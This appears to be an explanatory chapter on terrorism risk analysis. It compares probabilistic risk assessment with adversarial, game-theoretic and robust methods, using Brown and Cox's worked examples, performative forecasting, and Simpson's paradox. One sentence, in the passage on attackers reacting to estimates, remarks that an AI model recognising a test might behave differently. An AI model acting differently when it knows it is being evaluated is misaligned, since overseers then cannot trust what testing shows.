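Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, applied several methods to the same illustrative examples of screening shipping containers for radiological materials. Some methods treat the terrorist's decision as something the defender is uncertain about, while others treat it as the terrorist's own choice. The comparison included event trees, decision trees, Bayesian networks (which show how uncertain events depend on one another), influence diagrams (which add decisions to such a network), game theory and combinations of methods.

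They found that judging the likelihood of each attacker decision is complex, especially when the attacker adapts to the defences. Methods that model the attacker divide this judgement into smaller ones and show how the risk changes when the defender acts. This supports the case for calculating the attacker's choice, although Parnell had helped to develop one of the types of model they compared.

The methods can lead to different decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will try to smuggle a device through a port next year, and a successful attempt would cost $10 billion. Better screening would cost $60 million and cut the smuggler's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.3. If the probability of an attempt stays at 1%, the screening reduces the expected loss from $80 million to $30 million, and the $50 million saved is less than the screening costs. If the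 smuggler would give up once his chance of success fell below 0.5, the screening would save the full $80 million and be worth buying. If he would use another port with weak screening instead, it would save nothing. Assuming a fixed probability of attack can therefore understate the value of a defence if the attacker would give up, or overstate it if he would go elsewhere.

Merrick and Parnell compared the methods with one another, not with a record of what smugglers had done. The optimisation models also lack a comparison with real behaviour. Brown and colleagues described theirs as validated by more than a hundred studies of vulnerable infrastructure by students and staff at the Naval Postgraduate School. Those studies may show that the models are practical and that officials find their advice useful, but they can't show that real attackers would choose the targets the models predict. For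 a stronger test, researchers could record each method's predictions before a port improved its screening, then check whether smugglers gave up, carried on or moved elsewhere. Ordinary contraband might provide enough cases, though terrorists may not respond as drug smugglers do.

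## What if the attacker reacts to the assessment itself?

An attacker who sees guards at one ferry terminal may go to the other. Brown and Cox argue that he may also react to the risk assessment, so an estimate can become wrong or right because he has read it.

### Two attackers who read the ranking

In their first example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker sees the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work, so he carries out the third. If the experts had put a different attack third, he would have carried out that one instead, so he never carries out the attack they rank as most likely.

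Suppose the experts gave the five attacks probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. When the third attack happens, their Brier score is 0.985. Someone who knew nothing and gave each attack 0.2 would score 0.8, which is better. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, make the general point that a judgement can be less accurate than a random guess if the adversary uses it to decide where to attack.

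The attacker in their second example has little idea which attacks would succeed, so he attempts whichever one the assessment ranks as most likely to succeed. Any ranking would therefore predict his choice correctly, and Brown and Cox conclude that a random number generator would be as accurate as the experts. This is true for predicting what he will attempt, but not for predicting whether he will succeed. The saboteur had a 0.5 chance of success at the ferry terminal and 0.2 at the depot. If a random ranking put the depot first, he would attack it, but the ranking would still be wrong about which attack was more likely to succeed.

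The two examples differ in the attacker's rule for using the experts' estimates, so the estimates themselves might be identical. An earthquake doesn't react to estimates, so publishing a higher one doesn't change its probability. Similarly, a pump doesn't run better because an engineer is testing it. But a person might work harder during a test, and an AI model that recognises a test might also behave differently.

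Brown and Cox connect this to the theory of common knowledge, in which each side's behaviour can depend on what it knows about the other's knowledge. A defender who works out the first attacker's rule will guard the third attack on the list. If the attacker realises this, he will choose another, and the defender may foresee that too. So to predict the attacker, the defender needs to know both his rule and whether he knows that she knows it.

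Ezell and Collins (2011) objected in a letter to the editor that these were "simple toy examples" and did not show that Brown and Cox's methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Their examples do disprove the claim that there is "no fundamental difference" between terrorists and engineered systems. But their attackers are hypothetical, so the examples don't show how often real groups read risk assessments or what they do with them.

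### Forecasts that stay true after publication

Economists argued about this problem long before anyone applied PRA to terrorism. Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped found game theory, argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change the activity it was predicting. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give a modern example in *Performative Prediction*. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and make it busy.

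In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which can't affect events, from public ones, which can. Let R(p) be the probability of an attack after the defender publishes the figure p. The forecast is correct if R(p) = p. They showed that at least one such figure exists as long as R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the response. Herbert Simon published a similar result for election forecasts in the same year.

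A graph shows why. The horizontal axis is the published figure and the vertical axis is the resulting probability, both running from 0 to 1. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Because a probability can't be below 0 or above 1, the line plotting the attacker's response starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. If that line is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

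Suppose a group becomes less willing to attack as the published probability rises, because it expects the police to be better prepared. If R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, the results are:

| Published probability | Resulting probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.32 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

An expert who ignored the effect of publication might publish 0.8 and be badly wrong, whereas a published estimate of 0.5 would remain correct. She could find 0.5 before publishing by calculating what the attack probability would be if she published 0.8, then what it would be if she published that result, and so on. Her figures would be 0.8, 0.32, 0.61, 0.44, 0.54 and so on, getting closer to 0.5. This fits Ezell and colleagues' view that every attack probability assumes a baseline, since the baseline could include the attacker having read the estimate. But if each percentage point of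 change in the forecast moved the attack probability by more than one point, her figures would swing further and further from the stable value.

Brown and Cox wrote that there is "no mathematical or practical reason" to expect attackers' responses to confirm the estimates in general. If the response is continuous, the 1954 result gives a mathematical reason to expect that *some* estimate would be confirmed, but not that it would be the experts' estimate.

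To find a stable forecast, the forecaster has to know the whole response, including how far people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If the group gives the published figure only half as much weight, the response becomes R(p) = 0.8 − 0.3p and the stable forecast is about 0.62. Publishing 0.5 would then give an attack probability of 0.65. In Palacio-Vera's model, correct public forecasts are sometimes possible without this knowledge, but the model describes a very large number of people who each have a negligible effect, unlike a single terrorist group.

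In economics, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

### An attacker with a threshold

The 1954 result does not apply if the attacker's response changes abruptly at some published probability. Suppose the attacker strikes if the published probability is below 0.5 and otherwise does not attack. Then no published probability is correct, because any figure below 0.5 makes the attack certain and any figure of 0.5 or more prevents it.

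In *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022), Gupta and Ramdas credit almost the same example to the statisticians Dawid and Oakes, who used it in 1985 to show that no fixed forecasting method can stay calibrated against every opponent.

This problem is more serious if real responses jump instead of changing gradually. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites Henshel's 1995 view that continuous reactions are socially unrealistic and that the theorem therefore rarely applies. Continuous reactions seem more realistic for elections than for terrorism. Thousands of voters may each change their minds at a different point, so the vote total moves gradually. One group deciding whether to carry out one attack is more likely to have a single threshold at which its decision changes.

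A stable forecast is possible again if the attacker randomises. Suppose he always attacks when the published probability of attack is 0.4 or lower and never attacks when it is 0.6 or higher. Between those figures, his chance of attacking falls steadily from 1 to 0. If the published figure is 0.5, he attacks half the time, so the forecast is correct.

The defender's ignorance can have the same effect. Suppose the attacker has a sharp threshold, but the defender doesn't know where it is and thinks any value between 0.3 and 0.7 is equally likely. If she publishes 0.5, there is a 50% chance that his threshold is higher and he attacks. Her forecast is then correct as a degree of belief, even though he isn't randomising. This is probably the best reply for those who defend experts' estimates, because they never claimed that an attack probability was more than a degree of belief. But if he attacks,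 she learns that his threshold is above 0.5, and her next stable forecast is 0.58. As she learns more about his threshold, she gets closer to the case in which no forecast is correct.

She could also randomise her own forecasts. Suppose she tosses a coin each time and publishes either 0.49 or 0.51. The attacker with a threshold of 0.5 strikes after every 0.49 and never after 0.51. Her average forecast is 0.5 and he attacks half the time, so she is right on average, but each figure is badly wrong when checked separately. Gupta and Ramdas explain that randomising can keep a forecaster calibrated only if the opponent doesn't see the result of the draw before he acts. An attacker who reads the published assessment has seen the result, so randomising fails against him.

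*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves a more favourable result by using a gentler test. If the test treats nearly equal figures, such as 0.499 and 0.501, in nearly the same way, a randomised forecaster can learn to pass it even when a small change in the forecast causes an abrupt change in the response. She doesn't have to know the response in advance, but she has to publish many forecasts and see what follows. For the simplest test, whether her forecasts are right on average, Perdomo's formula guarantees an error of at most 0.1, with 95% confidence, after about 6,300 forecasts. A department that published one assessment every two years would need more than 12,000 years to reach that number, although the method might do better than its guarantee.

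Gupta and Ramdas suggest publishing a narrow range instead. A forecaster who says "0.45 to 0.55" is judged as having said 0.55 if the attack happens and 0.45 if it doesn't. This small allowance lets her become calibrated over many forecasts without randomising, and faster than if she did randomise. But for an official deciding whether to hire guards, the range is little different from a forecast of 0.5.

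### When a correct forecast doesn't help

Even a forecast that stays true after publication may be a bad one to publish. Suppose an attack in the table above would cost $100 million. Publishing the correct probability of 0.5 gives an expected loss of $50 million. Publishing a false probability of 1 deters the group, which lowers the actual probability to 0.2 and the expected loss to $20 million. The false forecast would probably stop working once the group noticed that the predicted attacks seldom came.

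Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish "stable" forecasting models from "optimal" ones. A model is stable if no other model would better fit the events that follow its publication. It is optimal if no other model would have forecast more accurately had it been published instead. Checking a stable model against the record gives no reason to change it, because the record doesn't show what would have happened after a different forecast.

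In an extreme example from Perdomo, the true probability is one percentage point above the published figure if that figure is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single figure is exactly right, but a forecaster can be right on average by randomising between 50% and a slightly higher figure. The event then happens about half the time, and her forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens. If she published 0% instead, the probability would be 1%. She would be wrong by one point but would predict individual events far better. If the event were an attack causing $100 million in damage, the expected loss would also fall from about $50 million to $1 million.

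Sometimes assessors could make any one of several forecasts and be correct. If the saboteur attempts whichever attack the assessment ranks first, they could correctly forecast that he would choose the depot or that he would choose the terminal. The expected loss, however, is $20 million at the depot and $200 million at the terminal. An honest ranking by chance of success would put the terminal first, so he would choose it.

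Scoring experts on accuracy doesn't solve this and may make it worse. Suppose publishing a forecast of 0.5 would make the probability of an attack 0.5, and publishing 0.9 would make it 0.9. The expected squared error is 0.25 for the first forecast and 0.09 for the second, so an expert who wants a good score should publish 0.9, although this makes an attack more likely. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes procedures that remove this incentive. The forecaster improves her forecast while treating the probability of the event as fixed, then updates that probability and repeats. Her final forecast depends on where she started instead of on which forecast scores best. However, the procedures don't lead her to the forecast with the smallest loss.

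### Keeping the assessment secret

The simplest reply to Brown and Cox's two examples is that the defender can hide the assessment from the attacker. The full 2006 BTRA report is classified, so a terrorist group probably couldn't have based its plans on the ranking. Brown and Cox accept that secrecy would stop an attacker from exploiting the results directly, but argue that PRA could still mislead the defender, because the attacker may do his own research.

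Secrecy also can't hide all of the assessment's effects. A forecast is private in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense only if it has no effect on events, and the department produced the BTRA to influence spending. Suppose a government divides 100 guards among five sites in proportion to its secret probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. The sites get 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 guards. An attacker who counts the guards can work out the ranking and choose the third site without reading the report.

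Brown and Cox's comparison with earthquakes uses an attacker of this kind. He assumes that the defender will prioritise what she values most, and he chooses his target accordingly. The defender could confuse him by spreading the guards evenly, but then the assessment would not affect where they went. Secrecy works better for defences that are hard to observe, such as undercover investigations, than for guards and barriers.

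Hiding the assessment has drawbacks too. It kept the National Research Council's outside reviewers from checking the 2006 report. It may also miss a chance to deter attacks, since Brown and Cox think revealing credible information about research and countermeasures could reduce the threat.

### Publishing a forecast for each defence

The defender can publish what she expects under each set of defences instead of a single probability. The decision tree gave these predictions for the two ferry terminals, assuming an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible. Losses are in millions of dollars and exclude the cost of the guards.

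| Guards at | Predicted target | Expected loss there | Expected loss at the other terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | North | 200 | 180 |
| North | South | 180 | 40 |
| South | North | 200 | 36 |
| Both | North | 40 | 36 |

This attacker gains nothing by reading the table and then doing something else. If only North has guards, he can prove the forecast wrong by attacking North, but he will do an expected $40 million of damage instead of $180 million. A self-defeating forecast is dangerous when the defender has left something unprotected because of it. If she instead chose her defences by the largest loss in each row, the decision tree's limit on her losses holds whether or not he follows the forecast.

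An official can also use the table to help decide whether to add guards. A single stable forecast of 0.5 that holds with today's guards doesn't give her the probability after she adds more. Perdomo similarly distinguishes a stable forecast from the best one. A forecaster can reach a stable forecast just by checking her figures against events, but to find the best one she needs a model of how events respond to each forecast she might publish.

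But publication could still help an attacker who didn't know the figures. A group that thought North was the only worthwhile target would learn from the second row that South is unguarded and almost as valuable. The defender could publish where her guards are and keep the loss estimates secret, though anyone who can see the terminals may be able to guess them. And if the table's probabilities come from experts instead of a calculation, the original problem recurs in each row, because an attacker who reads the probabilities might avoid the target rated most likely.

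## What if the attacker knows something the defender does not?

An attacker can know more than the defender without seeing her assessment, because he can do his own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker can find out whether a plan will work before he commits to it.

### Two plans and one budget

The attacker can attempt plan A or plan B, but not both, and cares only about succeeding. At first, both sides know that A has a 0.3 chance of success and B has a 0.6 chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills 1 million people. The defender can choose either a heavy defence against one plan, which would cut the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000, or a light defence against both, which would cut them to 200,000. Neither defence changes the chance of success, so the attacker would switch plans only because of something he learns.

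If the attacker can't learn anything more, he attempts B. A heavy defence against B then leaves 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 expected deaths, compared with 120,000 for a light defence against both, so the defender should concentrate on B.

Now suppose he can find out for certain whether B will work. There is a 0.6 chance that he learns it will, and attempts it. There is a 0.4 chance that he learns it won't, and attempts A instead, which succeeds with probability 0.3. The expected deaths are:

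- No defence: 0.6 × 1 million + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 million = 720,000
- Heavy defence against B: 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 million = 180,000
- Light defence against both: 0.6 × 200,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 200,000 = 144,000

Concentrating on B saves 540,000 lives and splitting the defence saves 576,000, so the defender should now split it.

The attacker might also be able to research both plans. Brown and Cox assume that he then attempts A if A will work (probability 0.3), B if only B will work (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42), and neither otherwise (0.28). The table gives the expected deaths in all three cases.

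| Defence | He can research B only | He can research neither | He can research both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 720,000 | 600,000 | 720,000 |
| Heavy against A | 612,000 | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy against B | 180,000 | 60,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 144,000 | 120,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox don't consider an attacker who can research only A. He would attempt A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7, and the expected deaths would be the same as in the last column.

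Brown and Cox attribute the mistake of concentrating on B to traditional PRA, which they say would give B a probability of 1. But that probability comes from calculating the attacker's best choice, as a decision tree does, without accounting for his research. An event tree that uses experts' probabilities might do better, because it would favour splitting the defence if the experts gave the attacker, for whatever reason, more than a 0.2 chance of choosing A. The example therefore counts against a simple decision tree at least as much as against the method that Ezell and colleagues defended.

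The event tree would still underestimate the losses if the experts correctly judged that the attacker will attempt A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, but the analyst kept the original chances of success. With a light defence against both, the tree gives 0.4 × 0.3 × 200,000 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 200,000 = 96,000 expected deaths, when the correct figure is 144,000. An attacker who attempts B only when he knows it will work always succeeds with it, so his research changes the chance that an attack succeeds, P(S|A), as well as the chance that he attempts it, P(A). An attacker who waits for good odds also changes both.

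### How good does the attacker's research have to be?

The attacker's research matters only if it can change what he does. In a variation by Brown and Cox, research moves B's chance of success from 0.6 to either 0.4 or 0.8, and A's from 0.3 to either 0.25 or 0.35. B's lowest chance, 0.4, is still higher than A's highest, 0.35, so the attacker attempts B whatever he learns, and the defender should concentrate on B.

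A small improvement in the attacker's research can turn it from harmless to important. Suppose he can test B before attempting it, and the test is equally accurate whether or not B will work. If the test is right 75% of the time, a bad result lowers B's chance of success from 0.6 to 0.33. That is still higher than A's 0.3, so he attempts B anyway. If the test is right 80% of the time, a bad result lowers B's chance to 0.27, and he switches to A.

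If the test is right less than about 78% of the time, a heavy defence against B leaves 60,000 expected deaths. If the test is more accurate than that, the same defence leaves 180,000, and splitting the defence becomes the better choice. With a test that is right 80% of the time, splitting leaves about 122,000.

So the defender needs to know only whether the attacker can learn enough to change his mind, not everything he knows. For many real plans, this may be easier to judge than the exact chance of success. But when he can learn only just enough, or not quite enough, a small mistake about his research could lead her to choose the wrong defence.

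### Uncertainty sets and robust decisions

If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can research, she doesn't know which column of the table applies. In Brown and Cox's three cases, the probability that he attempts A is 0.4, 0 or 0.3, and all three values are compatible with what she knows. Brown and Cox call a collection of possible probabilities like this an uncertainty set. (At one point their article gives 1 instead of 0 for the second case, but this contradicts its own figures.)

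They recommend the robust decision, which is the option whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest. In the table, the worst expected loss is 612,000 for a heavy defence against A, 342,000 for a heavy defence against B and 144,000 for a light defence against both. The robust decision is therefore to defend lightly against both, and the defender can reach it without estimating how likely each of the three cases is.

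The approach comes from robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics that Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis surveyed in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (2010). The analyst specifies only a set of values that uncertain quantities might take, rather than the usual probability distribution, and looks for a decision that is acceptable for every value in the set. Bertsimas and colleagues think this may be the only reasonable approach when the uncertainty isn't random or when little is known about the distribution. Both conditions could apply to an attacker's private research.

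*Robust Allocation of a Defensive Budget Considering an Attacker's Private Information* combines robust optimisation with game theory for a defender who may not know what a terrorist is trying to achieve.

One objection to planning for the worst case is that it is too cautious. If the attacker can't do any research, splitting the defence causes 60,000 more expected deaths than concentrating on B. The robust decision would still be to split if the defender thought there was only a 1% chance that the attacker could research B, even though splitting would then leave about 120,000 expected deaths, compared with about 61,000 from concentrating on B.

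Bertsimas and colleagues reply that robust decisions need not be so conservative, and illustrate this with an investor who wants a high return and a low probability of losing money. Using 300 months of past returns on ten assets, they compared an exact probabilistic solution with three robust ones. When the past returns described the future perfectly, the exact solution was better, but its probability of a loss was at most two or three percentage points lower than with the two better robust methods. When they altered each return at random by up to 2%, one of the robust methods always beat the exact solution. They ran only one random trial, although they described its results as typical.

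The robust calculations were also much faster. Eight versions of the exact problem took about 5.2 hours on a laptop, while 600 robust versions took less than ten minutes. This supports Brown and Cox's claim that a robust decision is often easier to compute. But the investor's uncertainty came from noise in market data, so the results don't show how well the method works against someone looking for weaknesses.

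A robust decision is more cautious when the set is larger. One way to limit the set's size is to assume that only some of the uncertain quantities will differ from their expected values at once. Suppose there are 100 such quantities, and a plan is safe as long as no more than 30 of them deviate, however badly. A formula in the survey then puts the probability that the plan fails at no more than e^(−30²/200), or about 1.1%. The formula assumes that the quantities vary independently and are equally likely to be too high or too low. Attackers who share what they have learned could make the quantities vary together, and the defender could not then rely on the 1.1%.

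### Does research by the attacker reduce the risk?

Brown and Cox say that the defender's risk in their example is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because he may find that neither is worth attempting. This is true of the probability of an attack, which is 0.72 in that case and 1 in the other two cases.

It isn't true of the expected number of deaths. The attacks he gives up would have failed, and failed attacks kill nobody in the example. His research raises the probability of a *successful* attack from 0.6 to 0.72. If the defender chooses the best defence for each case, she can expect 60,000 deaths when he can research neither plan and 144,000 when he can research B or both. Only a heavy defence against A leads to fewer expected deaths when he can research both, because he then attempts A, which she has defended, even when both plans would work.

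Failed attacks can do harm in practice, by causing panic or an expensive response. But for the remark to hold in this example, each failure would have to do as much harm as 210,000 deaths, which is more than a successful attack would do against either kind of defence.

Brown and Cox conclude from their remark that defenders should try to make attacks look less worthwhile to attackers. This advice still makes sense if the defender can convince an attacker that no plan will work. But she should not want him to learn which plan *will* work, so the two kinds of information need to be treated separately.

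### Assigning probabilities to what the attacker has learned

A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can research could assign a probability to each possibility instead of preparing for the worst. Let p be the probability that he can't research either plan, and suppose the only other possibility is that he can research B. The expected deaths are:

- Heavy defence against B: 60,000p + 180,000(1 − p) = 180,000 − 120,000p
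- Light defence against both: 120,000p + 144,000(1 − p) = 144,000 − 24,000p

Concentrating on B is better if p, the chance that the attacker is uninformed, is above 0.375. Below that, splitting the defence is better.

The dividing line moves if an informed attacker can learn more. If the attacker researches either both plans or neither, concentrating on B is better only when p is above about 77%. A defender who puts p at 60% should concentrate on B in the earlier case but split her defence in this one. She therefore has to consider what an informed attacker would know as well as how likely he is to be informed.

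This reply can be combined with an uncertainty set. Suppose the alternative is research on B only, and the defender is confident that p lies between 50% and 90% but can't be more precise. Within that range, expected deaths are at most 120,000 if she concentrates on B and 132,000 if she splits, so the robust decision is now to concentrate on B. If the range is 20% to 90%, the maximums are 156,000 and 139,200, so she should split. If she is sure of a single value of p, the set has one member and the robust decision is the one with the lowest expected loss.

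The defender can also calculate the value of better intelligence about the attacker. If p is 50%, her best choice is to concentrate on B, with 120,000 expected deaths. If she could find out whether he can research B before choosing, she would expect 60,000 deaths half the time and 144,000 the other half, an average of 102,000. Finding out would therefore save 18,000 lives on average. Nikoofal and Gümüs address this kind of question in *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information in Government's Defensive Resource Allocation* by comparing settings in which the government has different information.

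### Can analysts allow for knowledge they lack?

In their letter to the editor, Ezell and Collins said that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know when assessing the probability of an attack, and called this an "obvious fact". Brown and Cox replied that analysts "cannot condition on knowledge that they do not have". They also made the argument formally. If the attacker has a finer "information partition" than the defender, meaning that he can distinguish between situations that look the same to her, the probabilities of his actions can be mathematically unmeasurable for her.

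An information partition groups together the situations that someone can't tell apart. In the example, the attacker who has researched B can tell "B will work" from "B will fail", but the defender can't. The attacker attempts B in the first situation and A in the second, so the defender doesn't know which one he will attempt.

But she can average over the two situations. She knows there is a 0.6 chance that B will work, so her probability that he attempts B is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Brown and Cox calculated their own figure this way. Her forecast is less informative because she lacks his knowledge, but she can still make one. In their original article, Brown and Cox accepted that analysts can use decision trees or game trees to model what an attacker may learn, but they complained that PRA, as its defenders practised it, did not do so.

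Rios and Rios Insua's adversarial risk analysis goes further by allowing for uncertainty about the attacker's aims, beliefs and estimates together. In one of their invented examples, a defender is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on flights. She thinks there is a 0.8 chance that she faces one class of attacker and a 0.2 chance that she faces another. For each class, a computer draws 10,000 possible sets of aims and beliefs and works out what an attacker with each set would do. The first class attempts a hijacking in 84% of the draws and the second in 39%, so the overall probability is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75. The defender's utility, where higher is better, is 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

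The 0.75 is built on many guesses, but the defender doesn't need a precise estimate to make her decision. Given her utilities, marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 31%. The probability is higher than that for both classes, so she should use marshals even if her weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are badly wrong.

The attacker's choice may also depend on what he expects the defender to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) explains that the defender can stop this reasoning when she lacks the information to continue. Rios and Rios Insua have her use a "noninformative" distribution at that point, such as one that treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She then varies this distribution, and if her best decision changes, she needs more intelligence before relying on the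 result.

Brown and Cox's example shows why this check is necessary. A defender who knows nothing about the attacker's research might treat every value of p as equally likely, which gives an average of 50% and favours concentrating on B. But she has no evidence that p is above 37.5%, so the recommendation comes from her choice of distribution. She could look for evidence in the records of past plots, which might show how often similar groups tested a plan before attempting it and how often a bad result made them change it. However, groups that were never caught may have done better research than the ones in the records.

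Neither robust decisions nor probabilities help with a plan that the defender hasn't thought of. Suppose the attacker has found a plan C that has a 0.8 chance of success whichever of the three defences the defender chooses. If he can't research A or B, he attempts C, and she can expect 800,000 deaths. C is missing from both her uncertainty set and her event tree. Critics had found the same gap in the reactor study, but here the attacker is looking for it.

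### Elite and ordinary attackers

An attacker can know more than the defender even without doing research before an attack. In Brown and Cox's second example, the attacker knows who carried out past attacks. The defender has records of 2,111 attacks of two types, but doesn't know that the group has both elite and ordinary members.

| Attackers | Type A: successes / attempts | Success rate | Type B: successes / attempts | Success rate |
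|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 / 1,000 | 0.50 | 10 / 11 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary | 5 / 100 | 0.05 | 100 / 1,000 | 0.10 |
| All | 505 / 1,100 | 0.46 | 110 / 1,011 | 0.11 |

The defender sees only the last row, where type A seems about four times as likely to succeed, so she strengthens her defences against it. But type B has the higher success rate for both kinds of attacker. Type A looks easier overall because elite members made 1,000 of the 1,100 type A attempts and only 11 of the type B ones.

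Suppose the new defences make all the attackers switch to type B. Before the change, 615 of the 2,111 attacks succeeded, or 29%. The defender expects this rate to fall to 11%, based on the last row of the table. But if each kind of attacker keeps the success rate in the table, the overall rate rises to 49%. Brown and Cox conclude that the rate would roughly double for both elite and ordinary attackers.

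The example shows that the defender can't use the pooled figures to predict what her defences will do. It gives weaker support for the prediction that attacks would become more successful, because the 0.91 for elite attackers comes from only 11 attempts. Even so, a standard 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 0.59 to nearly 1, which is entirely above 0.50.

A more serious problem is that the elite attackers chose those 11 occasions. If type B is so much easier for them, it is strange that they used type A 99% of the time. Perhaps type A does more damage, or perhaps they attempted type B only when they had learned that it would work. This second effect can be large. In the main example, B has only a 0.6 chance of success before the attacker does any research, but it succeeds every time the attacker chooses it after research. If better defences forced the elite attackers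 to use type B on ordinary occasions too, their success rate might be well below 0.91. To predict this, the defender would have to know why the attackers chose each type of attack, as well as who they were.

### The same reversal in medical data

The reversal in Brown and Cox's second example is a well-known statistical effect called Simpson's paradox, which can occur without any adversary, although they present their examples as evidence of a fundamental difference between terrorists and natural or engineered systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes a treatment after which 20 of 40 patients recover, compared with 6 of 12 untreated patients. Both rates are 50%, but treated patients recover more often than untreated ones among both men (61% versus 57%) and women (44% versus 40%). The treatment seems useless overall because women recover less often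 and make up most of the treated group.

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a higher proportion of known cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the proportion was higher in China. Overall failure rates could similarly mislead an engineer comparing two models of pump if most of one model worked in clean water and most of the other in dirty water.

When statisticians know the groups, their standard remedy is to calculate what the success rate would be if everyone used one option, then do the same for the other. In Brown and Cox's data, elite members made 1,011 of the attacks and ordinary members made 1,100. If everyone had used type A, the success rate would be (1,011 × 0.50 + 1,100 × 0.05) / 2,111, or about 0.27. For type B it would be about 0.49, so the correction puts type B ahead. The correction works only if nothing else affects both the choice of attack and its success,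 which is doubtful if the elite attackers were choosing their occasions.

Adversaries are special in how they may respond to the defender's next move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rule, proved by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, for when a reversal can't happen. If an action makes an event more likely in every group, it also makes the event more likely overall, as long as it doesn't change the sizes of the groups. A treatment doesn't change how many of the patients are men, but new defences might change who attacks. If the elite members gave up and only the ordinary ones switched to type B, the success rate would be 10%. If the group trained more people until 80% of its attackers were elite, the rate could be 75%. Medicine has some of this problem too, since a treatment can change a patient's condition in ways that affect the outcome, but patients don't reorganise themselves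 to defeat the treatment.

Doctors can also avoid Simpson's paradox by assigning treatments at random, so that the treated and untreated groups are similar. A defender can't assign attackers to types of attack, but she could choose at random which sites get extra guards and compare the results. She would have to account for attackers who moved to the unguarded sites, because they would make the guards look more effective than they were. She might learn a lot from such an experiment with 2,111 attacks on record, but almost nothing with one attack every ten years.

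## Does threat times vulnerability times consequence direct defences well?

Brown and Cox's defender had 2,111 attacks on record and knew both success rates, but those rates could still lead her to strengthen the wrong defences. Brown and Cox blamed the formula she used, Risk = P(A) × P(S|A) × C, which multiplies threat, vulnerability and consequence. FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, calls this "a widely used approach". CISA's *Risk Analysis and Management for Critical Asset Protection (RAMCAP)* describes a seven-step version for infrastructure owners and operators.

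Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised RAMCAP and then the formula itself. He objected that the formula ignores correlations among its three factors, that the risks it produces cannot simply be added together, that its scores cannot show how best to divide a budget, and that its inputs are subjective and ambiguous. More careful use of probability can answer some of these objections, but not all.

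### When vulnerability and consequence rise together

In an invented example, a stadium holds events on half the days of the year. On event days anyone can walk in, so an attack would certainly succeed and cause $100 million in losses. On other days the stadium is locked and empty, so an attack would fail and there would be nothing to lose. The expected loss from an attack on a random day is 0.5 × $100 million + 0.5 × $0 = $50 million.

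Now suppose one team of analysts reports the stadium's average vulnerability, 0.5, and another reports its average consequence, $50 million. Multiplying the two gives only $25 million. The missing $25 million is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

average of (V × C) = average V × average C + covariance of V and C

A mistake of this size can change a ranking. If a museum has the same vulnerability (0.6) and consequence ($60 million) every day, its expected loss per attack is $36 million. Using the two teams' averages would rank the museum above the stadium, when the stadium should come first. Brown and Cox cited Cox's article for the general point that correlations can reverse the formula's rankings.

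Defining C as the loss *if the attack succeeds* fixes the problem in this case. An attack on the stadium succeeds only on event days, when the loss is $100 million, so the formula correctly gives 0.5 × $100 million = $50 million. With more complicated conditions, analysts can use a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of vulnerability and consequence. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted that conditional probabilities could in principle capture such dependence and still be multiplied.

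The BTRA already did much of this, because its branch probabilities depended on earlier steps and it estimated deaths separately for each scenario. Cox's objection is therefore stronger against methods that score each factor on its own than against event trees.

But a joint distribution of vulnerability and consequence doesn't show which day the attacker will choose. If he reads the events calendar, he will attack on an event day, and the expected loss will be $100 million, four times the figure calculated from the averages.

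### Losses that depend on more than one target

Cox's objection that the risks of separate targets cannot simply be added together is easiest to see in a network. If two power lines supply a town and either can carry the whole load, the town loses nothing when one line is cut but $100 million when both are. Analysts who assess the lines one at a time give each a risk of zero, so their total is also zero. But if there is a 10% chance that someone will attack both lines next year, and a 50% chance that such an attack cuts both, the expected loss is $5 million.

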